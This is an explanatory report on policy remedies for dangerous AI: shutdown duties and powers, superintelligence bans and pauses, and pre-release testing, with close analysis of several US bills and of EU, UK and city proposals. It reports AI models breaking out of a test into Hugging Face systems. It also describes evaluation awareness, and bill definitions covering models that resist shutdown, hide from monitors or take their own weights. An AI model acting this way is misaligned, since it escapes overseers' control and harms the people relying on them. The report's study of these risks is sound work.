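# Mandatory shutdown powers, superintelligence bans and voluntary pre-release testing of AI

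## Three ways to deal with dangerous AI models, and the terms used

On 16 September 2026 Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked a bill that would have made developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) build a "kill switch" into their systems, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 29 September Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked another bill, which would have required developers to give a federal safety board access to new models at least 45 days before release. The same day, President Donald Trump and a group of technology executives signed a voluntary accord on AI safety, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

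Neither bill got a vote. Their sponsors, John Kennedy of Louisiana and Mark Warner of Virginia, had asked for unanimous consent, a Senate procedure that passes a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. Two senators objected, one to each bill, which is little evidence of what the other ninety-eight thought. By early December Congress had still not enacted such a law, and the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes lawmakers as undecided about which ideas belong in one.

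Governments that fear catastrophic harm from AI have three main remedies, which act at different points in a model's development and use. A developer first trains a model, running a computation for weeks or months that adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model does its tasks well. The developer then checks and refines the model before releasing it to customers. A ban acts before training and forbids anyone to build a certain kind of system. Pre-release testing takes place between training and release and lets outsiders look for dangerous abilities in the model. A shutdown stops a model that is already running, after something has gone wrong.

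Companies use new models internally before they sell them, and harm can start at that stage. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, revealed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, during internal testing. A deadline counted back from the release date may not apply to a model at that stage. Kennedy's switch may not either, because he described it as a condition for anyone who is "going to sell an advanced AI model".

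### Duty or power, ban or pause, voluntary or mandatory

"Kill switch" is the popular name for two different legal devices. A shutdown duty obliges a developer to keep a working means of slowing or stopping its model. A shutdown power entitles the state to order that a model, or the data centre that runs it, slow down or stop. Kennedy's bill would create a duty: the companies, and not the federal government, would decide when to use the switch. So would the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House in July 2026. The Frontier Act, a House bill of the same month, contains a shutdown power, since the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". Both House bills appear in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

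The difference matters in an emergency. If the law imposes only a duty, the company that profits from a model also decides when to turn it off. If officials have only a power to order a shutdown, they may issue an order that nobody at the company is technically able to carry out quickly. Stopping can mean cutting off one customer, withdrawing the model from all users, halting a training run or powering down the machines. A model withdrawn from the market may still be running inside the company.

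A superintelligence ban forbids developing or deploying AI that far exceeds human ability, with no end date. A pause halts the training or deployment of advanced AI until a stated condition is met. Most people in the field think nobody has built superintelligence yet, so a ban could leave today's products alone, whereas a pause interrupts work that companies are doing now. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want both a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI, according to an announcement cited by WLRN. The campaign group Irreplaceable, covered by the Associated Press, wants to halt development of all the most advanced models. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, defends this as a pause that would give a slow Congress time to write good law.

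In voluntary pre-release testing, a government body or another outsider tests an unreleased model, but the company may refuse the test and is not bound by the result. Mandatory pre-release testing is required by law. The law may require only the test, or it may also let an official block the release of a model that fails. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) identifies Warner's bill as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. The bill's 45-day requirement is for access, which does not by itself let anyone block a release. The September accord is entirely voluntary. When a reporter asked whether it bound the signatories, Trump called it "morally binding". The accord also deals mostly with audits, which examine whether a company's safety practices work as they should, rather than tests, which examine what a particular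 model can do.

Two public bodies do much of the government testing. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with the companies. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models and studies their risks.

A government can combine these remedies, and in practice each depends on the others. A ban on superintelligence needs testers to measure whether a system's abilities mean it is covered, and a power to stop developers who ignore the ban. An alarming test result changes nothing unless the company holds the model back or the state can force it to. The Frontier Act already combines two of the remedies, outside audits and a power to suspend development.

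### What the bills are about: frontier models, superintelligence and loss of control

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers usually identify frontier models by the amount of computation used in training, the cost of training, or the developer's revenue. Under a compute threshold, a rule applies to every model whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP). The European Union's AI Act has a threshold at 10^25 operations, and California's 2025 frontier AI law has one at 10^26.

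Training a standard language model takes about six operations per internal number, or parameter, for each fragment of text it trains on. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion fragments therefore takes about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 4.5 × 10^25, operations, which puts it above the European threshold and below the Californian one. A developer can do this calculation before training starts, so a compute threshold suits rules that must apply early. But because the threshold measures computation rather than ability, models as capable as those it once covered will fall below it as engineers find ways to get the same ability out of less computation.

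"Superintelligence" has no settled legal meaning. In the field, the word usually refers to a theoretical stage at which machines surpass people in every domain, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. This stage lies beyond artificial general intelligence, or AI that equals a human. The Associated Press uses the word more loosely for models that exceed human-level intelligence. Sanders and Casar's definition is broader still, since it includes systems that only match human performance. A ban might therefore start to apply years earlier or later depending on its wording.

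Trump has since added a second meaning. On the day of the accord, he signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents (full text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*). Croxton (2026) points out in *'Super Intelligence'* that the phrase already had a technical meaning, but the order gives it the existing statutory definition of AI. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people, which would include a program that recommends films.

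The order does not change statutes, and it does not apply where a law provides otherwise. But it told the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition within 60 days. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), Trump announced in November that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, would make the term mandatory, but neither the commission nor the White House immediately gave details. The terminology could cause confusion. A federal paper on "SI safety" may be about ordinary chatbots, and a superintelligence ban that used the government's term without its own definition would outlaw all AI.

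Loss of control means both that an AI system is acting outside human direction and that people cannot readily stop it. A criminal who uses a model to write malicious software is misusing it, but the model is still doing what a person wants. A model that strays from its instructions until an engineer ends the session has malfunctioned, but the engineer is still in charge. Associated Press distinguishes the two conditions, reporting unauthorised cyberattacks by AI systems as things that have happened and an AI that evades human control altogether as a worry about the future.

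Much of that worry concerns recursive self-improvement, which *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes as AI systems helping to build new models with little human involvement. The process is recursive because a better model can do more of the work on its successor. The models' share of the work can range from suggesting a few lines of code to an engineer to designing, running and judging a laboratory's experiments. The difficulty for lawmakers is that if each generation of models arrives sooner than the last, testers have fewer weeks to examine it, and more of the important events happen inside the company before any release. Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who introduced the Frontier Act with the California Republican Jay Obernolte, is reportedly reworking it to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement.

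### From the pause letter to the call for a prohibition

The modern debate began in March 2023 with an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. No leading laboratory paused in response, and no government imposed a moratorium.

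Governments turned to testing instead. At Bletchley Park in England, in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and a smaller group of governments and companies agreed to work together on testing models before release. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute at that time and the United States announced its own; in 2025 the two governments renamed them UK AISI and CAISI. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to define an intolerable level of risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. However, each company would set its own threshold and judge for itself whether it had crossed that threshold.

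The same year, California lawmakers passed a bill that included a shutdown duty, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The statement named conditions for lifting the prohibition, so it sits somewhere between a ban and a pause. The target had also changed since 2023, from the next model to a kind of system that the signatories did not want anyone to build under present conditions.

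### How to compare the options

A remedy has to work technically before its other merits matter. A shutdown works only if the switch still functions when someone needs it, and it may not if copies of the model are running elsewhere. Testing works only if the testers find the model's dangers. One known obstacle is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may lead it to behave better during testing than afterwards. A ban must set a limit that developers can recognise before they exceed it.

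Enforcement raises different problems. Large data centres are hard to hide, but an improvement in training methods is easier to conceal because it can fit in a short file. Voluntary testing has no legal enforcement by design, so it depends on companies keeping their word when a delay would cost them money. In the United States, it is also unclear whether the states or the federal government would do the enforcing. Congress could override state law with federal law, which is called preemption, but its members have not agreed on whether to do so.

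Any of these rules will sometimes stop a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. Suppose that a needless shutdown does harm C, that a disaster does harm H, and that an official puts the chance of disaster at p. If a shutdown would reliably prevent the disaster, ordering one does less expected harm when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p being greater than C / (C + H). If a disaster is 99 times as harmful as a needless shutdown, the official should order a shutdown whenever p is above 1 per cent. People who agree about the risk can still disagree about the order, because they put different values on C and H. The kind of harm also depends on the rule. A mistaken shutdown immediately disrupts firms and hospitals that rely on the model, a false alarm in testing delays a product, and a mistaken ban prevents discoveries that nobody can identify afterwards.

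Finally, each option has to be judged by its effect on competition with other countries. Cruz and the Trump administration have treated the race with China as more important than regulation, according to Roll Call, and that argument is stronger against some options than others. A test before release delays a developer by some weeks. A national shutdown order leaves foreign models running. A ban in one country gives the lead to any rival that doesn't also stop. How bad that would be depends on how dangerous superintelligence is. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist quoted by Associated Press, compares the attempt to build it to Russian roulette. If he is right, a country gains nothing by building it first, but if he is wrong, a country that stopped alone would have given its rivals the lead for no gain in safety.

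## What shutdown laws would require

A shutdown law must specify what has to stop. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, did this fairly fully. It would have applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, and to expensive modifications of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown". That meant stopping the training run, the finished model and any derivative (such as a version adapted by further training), so long as the developer controlled them.

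SB 1047 would have let developers decide when to shut down a model, but required them to write down the conditions in advance and take account of the risk that stopping would disrupt critical infrastructure. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a fine of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the training computation ($10 million for a model at the $100 million threshold), and up to 30 per cent for later violations. Operators of large computing clusters would also have needed to be able to cut off the machines a customer was using to train or run a covered model, which would have provided a backup if the developer's own shutdown mechanism failed.

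Senator Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would impose a simpler shutdown duty. Laboratories would have to build mechanisms that slow or halt their own AI agents if problems arise, according to The New York Sun's *This Republican Senator Wants AI Labs To Create Their Own ‘Kill Switch’*. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks, such as running code or making purchases, rather than only answering questions. The reach of a shutdown law would depend largely on what counts as an "advanced" model. Anews reported that Rand Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. A compute threshold would largely address that concern, since few hospitals train models at a cost of $100 million.

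### The AI Kill Switch Act

The House bill from Lieu and Moran, H.R. 9917, adds a shutdown power to the duty. The text cited here, the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is a print dated 13 July, ten days before they introduced the bill. The secretary of homeland security would have to issue rules within 90 days of enactment requiring companies to be able to stop a model from processing requests, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The secretary would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. Unlike SB 1047, the bill does not list training runs among the things a company must be able to stop.

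The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at market prices. The company must also operate the system or a product that incorporates it, offer it to outsiders through a hosted service or similar, and have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. "Such technology" could mean a single model or a whole product line. If it means a single model, one that goes on sale in March 2027 and earns $5 billion by December would bring its maker under the law only in January 2028, by which time the company may have replaced it. Counting revenue from the whole product line would close that gap. The secretary could settle the meaning, because the bill requires a review of both definitions within 90 days and every year after that.

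A company must report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it, and the secretary may issue an order in response. One kind of incident is conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. The other three kinds have no minimum harm: interference with a lawful instruction to shut down; a model's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The listed examples of loss of control are serious, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights (the numbers set during training), but they follow the word "including" and so do not limit the definition. Read literally, the definition could cover a customer-service program that developed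 a habit of flattering people to keep them talking.

The secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. An order could be issued only after an incident had occurred, not on the basis of a forecast alone, and the action would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Preserving the weights would make a shutdown under this bill reversible.

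A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and must obey in the meantime. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the petition fails. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Breaking the rules would cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. The order has no expiry date, which is strange for an emergency power.

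### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face breach?

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Ted Lieu's office, 2026) presents the bill as a remedy for the problems the breach caused, but it is less clear that the bill's definitions fit the breach.

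PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that the breach involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. The unreleased model had no customers and no revenue, so it could not have made OpenAI a covered company. But another OpenAI product might have done so, and a covered company's duty extends to any covered technology "of such covered entity". Technology is covered based on the cost of training, whether or not it has been released, so the law might have applied to the unreleased model. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in 2026 and earned nothing in 2025, so it has the revenue problem described above.

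The exclusion for tests is a bigger obstacle. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities. The bill requires red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, to take place "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's live systems were not one. The government could argue that the test ended when the break-in began. OpenAI could answer that the bill doesn't require "other structured testing" to take place in a controlled environment, and that the models were still working on the test they had been set.

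Even if the government won that argument, it would still have to show which kind of incident had occurred. Nobody has reported deaths or $100 million in damage, which leaves the loss-of-control definition. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes a system "that was directed to do something, and then did it". On his account, OpenAI set the goal, and only the means were unwelcome. But leaving the test environment looks much like altering a safety restriction without permission, which is one of the bill's examples. The breach probably meets the definition, but the exclusion for tests could easily defeat the case. Congress could fix this by excluding only incidents whose effects stay inside the test environment.

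### The FRONTIER Act

The bill from Obernolte and Trahan, H.R. 9925, avoids the problem by naming internal use. Under section 8 of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The power applies to any developer that has trained, or started training, a model above the compute threshold, whatever its revenue. (The print gives the threshold as "10✖26" operations. Taken literally that is 260, which a pocket calculator would soon exceed, and the drafters presumably meant 10^26.)

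Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The secretary can act before any harm occurs. In the Hugging Face case, the secretary could have acted only if further testing threatened damage on that scale, which is a much higher bar than anything in the loss-of-control clause of H.R. 9917.

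The procedure has two stages, a provisional order and a final order. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination, and the secretary can skip advance notice if the danger is too close to allow it. Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days, until 10 April, to decide. At the hearing, the secretary bears the burden of showing adequate evidence. The provisional order lapses by 15 April at the latest unless a final order replaces it. A final order issued on 10 April would run for 90 days, to 9 July, and the secretary could renew it any number of times, each time making a new finding based on the current facts.

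Until the final order was issued, a court could hear only constitutional challenges to the provisional one. In this example, a company might lose its main product for 40 days before a judge looked at the reasons. After that, the federal district court in Washington could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. H.R. 9917 lets a company go to court immediately but sets no end date for the order. A careful statute would combine H.R. 9917's earlier court access with the other bill's expiry dates.

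Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years. The bill would also limit executive power by making section 8 the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier developer on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

Both bills were still pending in the autumn. By 5 October, H.R. 9917 had cosponsors from both parties but no recorded votes, according to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk (2026). The last action listed for H.R. 9925 in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) is its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced.

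### Powers in Europe, and proposals in Britain and California

The European Union already has a power of this kind. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores a request can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2026. Providers can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts.

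Article 93 gives the Commission power over the market, so it suits a model that European customers can buy and that breaks the Act's rules. Before using this power, the Commission can inspect the model or negotiate binding commitments from its provider. The Act generally does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so others would mostly have to deal with an unreleased model that got out of control inside a laboratory.

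In Britain, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed amendments to add a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government rejected the amendments. The bill regulates essential services and the companies behind them, and the version introduced in November 2025 added large data centres. It already let ministers direct regulated companies to act on threats to national security, with fines of up to £17 million or 10 per cent of turnover for companies that disobeyed. The case for an explicit power is that those directions concern threats to networks and information systems, so a minister might not be able to use them to stop a dangerous model in a secure data centre.

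California returned to the subject in November 2026 with a report that included recommendations on shutdown. The state's 2025 frontier AI law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not require them to keep a working shutdown switch. The recommendations would become binding only if legislators passed a new statute. The FRONTIER Act might allow that, because its preemption clause bars states from regulating transparency, outside audits and incident reporting but does not mention shutdown.

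| Law or bill | Whom it covers | What triggers a stop | Who decides | Review | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Conditions the developer sets in advance | Developer | Ordinary courts | 10% of training compute cost; 30% for later violations |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Sellers of "advanced" models in the US | The company's own judgement | Company | None reported | None reported |
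| H.R. 9917 | Companies earning $500 million from a system with over $100 million in compute | A covered incident that has occurred | Company, or homeland security secretary by order | Reconsideration by the secretary; appeals court | $20 million a day |
| H.R. 9925, section 8 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary | Hearing; district court after a final order | $10 million a day; 10 years in prison |
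| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Commission judges a measure necessary and appropriate | European Commission | EU courts | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Whether $20 million a day is enough

A fine deters a company only if paying it is worse than obeying. Axios reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, that OpenAI was bringing in revenue at a rate of almost $70 billion a year. The figure came from unnamed sources, and OpenAI has not confirmed it. If it is right, the company takes in about $192 million a day. The maximum fine for defying an order under H.R. 9917 would then equal about two and a half hours of revenue, and the ordinary $2 million fine about 15 minutes.

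Revenue overstates what a company would lose by obeying, since a shutdown might stop only one model and would also save the cost of running it. If the model brings in half of all revenue and 40 per cent of that remains after running costs, shutting it down costs 0.5 × 0.4 × $192 million, or about $38 million a day, which is still nearly twice the fine. The fine would be much harder to bear for a company that only just qualifies, with revenue of $500 million a year, because it is more than 14 times that company's daily revenue of about $1.4 million.

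A percentage fine scales better. Under the European formula, three per cent of $70 billion is $2.1 billion, equal to 105 days of the top American fine. Under H.R. 9917, the attorney general could also ask a court to compel obedience, and few boards would consider openly defying a judge. The prison terms in the FRONTIER Act may deter more than either bill's fines, because executives cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders.

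### Should the company or the state hold the switch?

Under all of these proposals, company staff would carry out the shutdown, and the dispute is over who may decide on one. H.R. 9917 would not give officials access to developers' servers, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, so they could not shut down a system themselves.

A company can act faster than the government. Its engineers can see what a model is doing and know which customers depend on it, whereas a homeland security secretary has to establish that an incident has occurred and consult two other officials. Thierer told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He is probably right about an attack that lasts hours. His point is a weaker argument against keeping the power in reserve, because a company might know about a danger for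 weeks and carry on regardless, in which case a slow order would be better than none.

Incentives are a reason to let the state decide when to shut a system down. The company bears most of the harm from a needless shutdown but only part of the harm from a disaster, and the rest falls on strangers. At the 99-to-1 ratio of harms used earlier, a company that expected to bear only a tenth of the disaster's harm would wait until the chance of disaster passed about 9 per cent, even if nobody there was reckless. An official who counted all the harm would act at 1 per cent.

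But officials have their own reasons to misjudge. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* calls it "the catch" that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power, and a later administration of another party would worry other people. H.R. 9917 would also require companies to be able to suspend any account that the secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or just the company's terms of service, and an emergency order could include that step. The order must be proportionate to a real incident, but three of the four kinds of incident require no harm, so a secretary could use a harmless incident to justify silencing a particular user.

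Thierer also objects to the duty itself, because companies may treat the legal minimum as "a sort of false baseline of safety" and stop competing to exceed it. That could happen, but no federal baseline for shutdown exists now, so the rule would still raise the standard of any company with no working switch. Reason adds that years of approvals and paperwork held back commercial drones in the United States. The comparison is loose, since H.R. 9917 requires no approval before a company releases a model. Supporters overreach too. Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argues in the statement from Ted Lieu's office that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers from those who cannot. If so, the duty would cost developers little, but they would also have good reason to build the switch without a law.

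The best argument for a statutory shutdown power is that the federal government has already used an improvised one. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A government that fears a disaster will look for some law to act under, and Congress can choose whether that law defines danger, sets a deadline and includes a right to be heard. The FRONTIER Act is the better draft on those points, but its section 8 does not itself require companies to keep a working means of obeying an order. The shutdown duty in H.R. 9917 would fill that gap.

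### What an order can reach

Hosted models, which customers use over the internet, are easy to shut down. The weights sit on servers that the developer owns or rents, so the model stops working for everyone when the developer stops running it. If a cloud company also sells access to the model, that company may need a separate order. H.R. 9917 allows for this by covering companies that operate a system or incorporate it in a product, provided they pass the revenue test. A large medical software firm whose product uses another company's model could also be covered, so Paul's question about doctors has some basis.

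Customers' agents are harder to shut down. Many agents consist of a program on the customer's machine that sends each decision to a hosted model and carries out the reply. Stopping the model stops the decisions, but it does not reverse payments already made or stop software already installed on other computers. The program may also switch to a rival's model if its owner has set up a reserve supplier. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that businesses may lose services they depend on. The bill's provision for moving customers to a backup or an earlier version would help them, provided the earlier version does not have the fault that prompted the order.

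Shutdown laws mostly cannot reach models with published weights, because anyone can download the weights and run them outside the developer's control. SB 1047 allowed for this by limiting a full shutdown to what the developer controlled. H.R. 9917 covers companies that provide access through a hosted service or "other similar mechanism", but a downloadable file is not very similar to a hosted service. The secretary would have to consider how companies release weights when revising the definitions, but a revision could not recover copies already downloaded.

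The FRONTIER Act goes further on paper. Unless the secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. It binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. That would stop a company from relaunching a suspended model under a new name. But the order would not bind someone who had already downloaded the weights and runs the model alone, because that person is not acting in concert with anyone. A foreign developer with no American offices or assets could also ignore the order, and some of the strongest downloadable models, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, come from abroad.

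## What superintelligence bans would prohibit

A ban is meant to keep developers from building dangerous models, including the downloadable ones that a shutdown order cannot stop. How well it worked would depend largely on its wording.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Sanders introduced his combined ban and pause on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, and Representative Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later.

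The sponsors narrowed the ban between announcing it and introducing it. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from 3 September, covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the ban would have covered a product that was just going on sale. The later definition, from a press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires AI to exceed human performance across "most domains" and no longer mentions modification. Both versions also cover any AI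 able to disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government, even if it doesn't meet the performance test.

The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Counting integer operations stops developers from avoiding the rule by doing the arithmetic in whole numbers. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. Developers use fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a model, to repair models that misbehave. Read literally, the bill would stop them from fixing a dangerous fault in a model already in use, so it needs an exception for repairs.

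The pause could not end until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Nobody knows how long the staffing and rulemaking would take. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010, and the Senate took two more years to confirm a director. Opponents of AI could prolong the pause by denying the department funding or blocking its nominees. An administration that disliked the pause could end it early by hiring quickly and writing weak rules.

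Anyone who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a 10-year ban from the industry. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as legal action that forces a company to dissolve and give up its charter. A company might treat a daily fine as a business expense, but it could not treat dissolution that way. However, a court might hesitate to dissolve a company that millions of customers rely on, and the penalty would deter very little if nobody expected a court to use it.

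The bill would also make it US policy to seek a worldwide ban through international agreements, work with allies and export controls. Both versions went to committee and will lapse if this Congress doesn't pass them before it ends in January 2027.

### The British bill and its "precursors"

The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026, defines superintelligence by the damage a system could do to British security rather than how intelligent it is. The campaign group ControlAI wrote the bill with help from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. ControlAI's draft text, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the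 armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Mondaq (2026) gives a nearly identical definition for the bill as introduced.

A prosecutor could hardly prove that a system had this ability before the system used it. Most of the draft therefore deals with "precursors", meaning things that bring superintelligence closer. The home secretary would monitor computing power by requiring major suppliers to record who uses it, how much they use and what for. Developers would have to take precautions against making their systems better at doing four things with little human direction: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. The draft would also forbid automated AI research, in which AI systems choose how to build other AI systems without a person approving each stage.

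Under the British draft, individuals could go to prison for life, and companies could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. After a conviction, the court would normally have to order that the model and the equipment used to make it be destroyed. H.R. 9917, the American shutdown bill, would instead preserve the weights. The British draft also includes a shutdown power. The home secretary could order a developer to stop for up to six months if its system's capabilities were approaching a dangerous level, even if the developer had broken no law.

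The four skills cover a lot of ordinary work. Under the draft, deliberately trying to improve one of them counts as facilitating superintelligence, which carries the life sentence. This could apply to a bank that upgrades an automated trading program, or a security company whose software breaks into clients' networks to find weaknesses before criminals do. The rule on automated research could reach a university student who leaves a program running overnight to find the best design for a small neural network. Regulations could, and would have to, narrow these categories.

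The draft does not apply to work done wholly outside the United Kingdom, which includes most frontier training. It would therefore require the government to seek an international ban and to hold a ministerial meeting on the subject in each half of the year. Figueiredo reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that the government does not support the bill. Private members' bills like this one very rarely become law.

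### A city ordinance and a public statement

On 4 November 2026 the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted 7–0 for a superintelligence ban. The clause that appears in RedState's *Bloomington Drew a Line for Superintelligent AI. Now Try Enforcing It* (2026) forbids anyone to distribute or deploy superintelligence in the city, with fines of up to $2,500 a day. That wording does not forbid development, so a laboratory could have built a superintelligence in Bloomington and sold it elsewhere. Mayor Kerry Thomson soon announced a veto.

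The ordinance defines superintelligence as technology capable of "vastly outperforming any human" in measures of intelligence and of improving itself, according to Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026). Councilmember Dave Rollo, who wrote the ordinance, said the city could not yet enforce it because experts disagree about where that threshold lies. He wanted hundreds of cities to pass similar laws until state and federal lawmakers took the issue seriously. A law that sends people to prison for 20 years needs a more precise definition than one that is mostly symbolic.

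The October 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute is instead vague about when the prohibition would end. Its signatories want a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence "safely and controllably", along with "strong public buy-in". They did not say how much agreement would be enough or who would decide.

Bloomington tried to set numerical thresholds for much the same conditions. RedState describes a repeal procedure in which scientists would first have to agree with 99.9999 per cent certainty that the technology was safe, and more than 95 per cent of registered voters would then have to approve. No real electorate could reach the voting threshold, because registered voters who did not vote would count as opposed. RedState treats the vote as part of the final ordinance, but Indiana Public Media reports that the council removed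 it. Nobody knows how to measure the safety of an unbuilt machine to one part in a million. The two conditions in the statement make sense as political goals, but a legislature that adopted them would have to appoint someone to judge whether they had been met.

### The draft treaty

The most precise proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full text of a treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would prohibit new training above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the American bill's threshold. Training between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller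 runs would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models.

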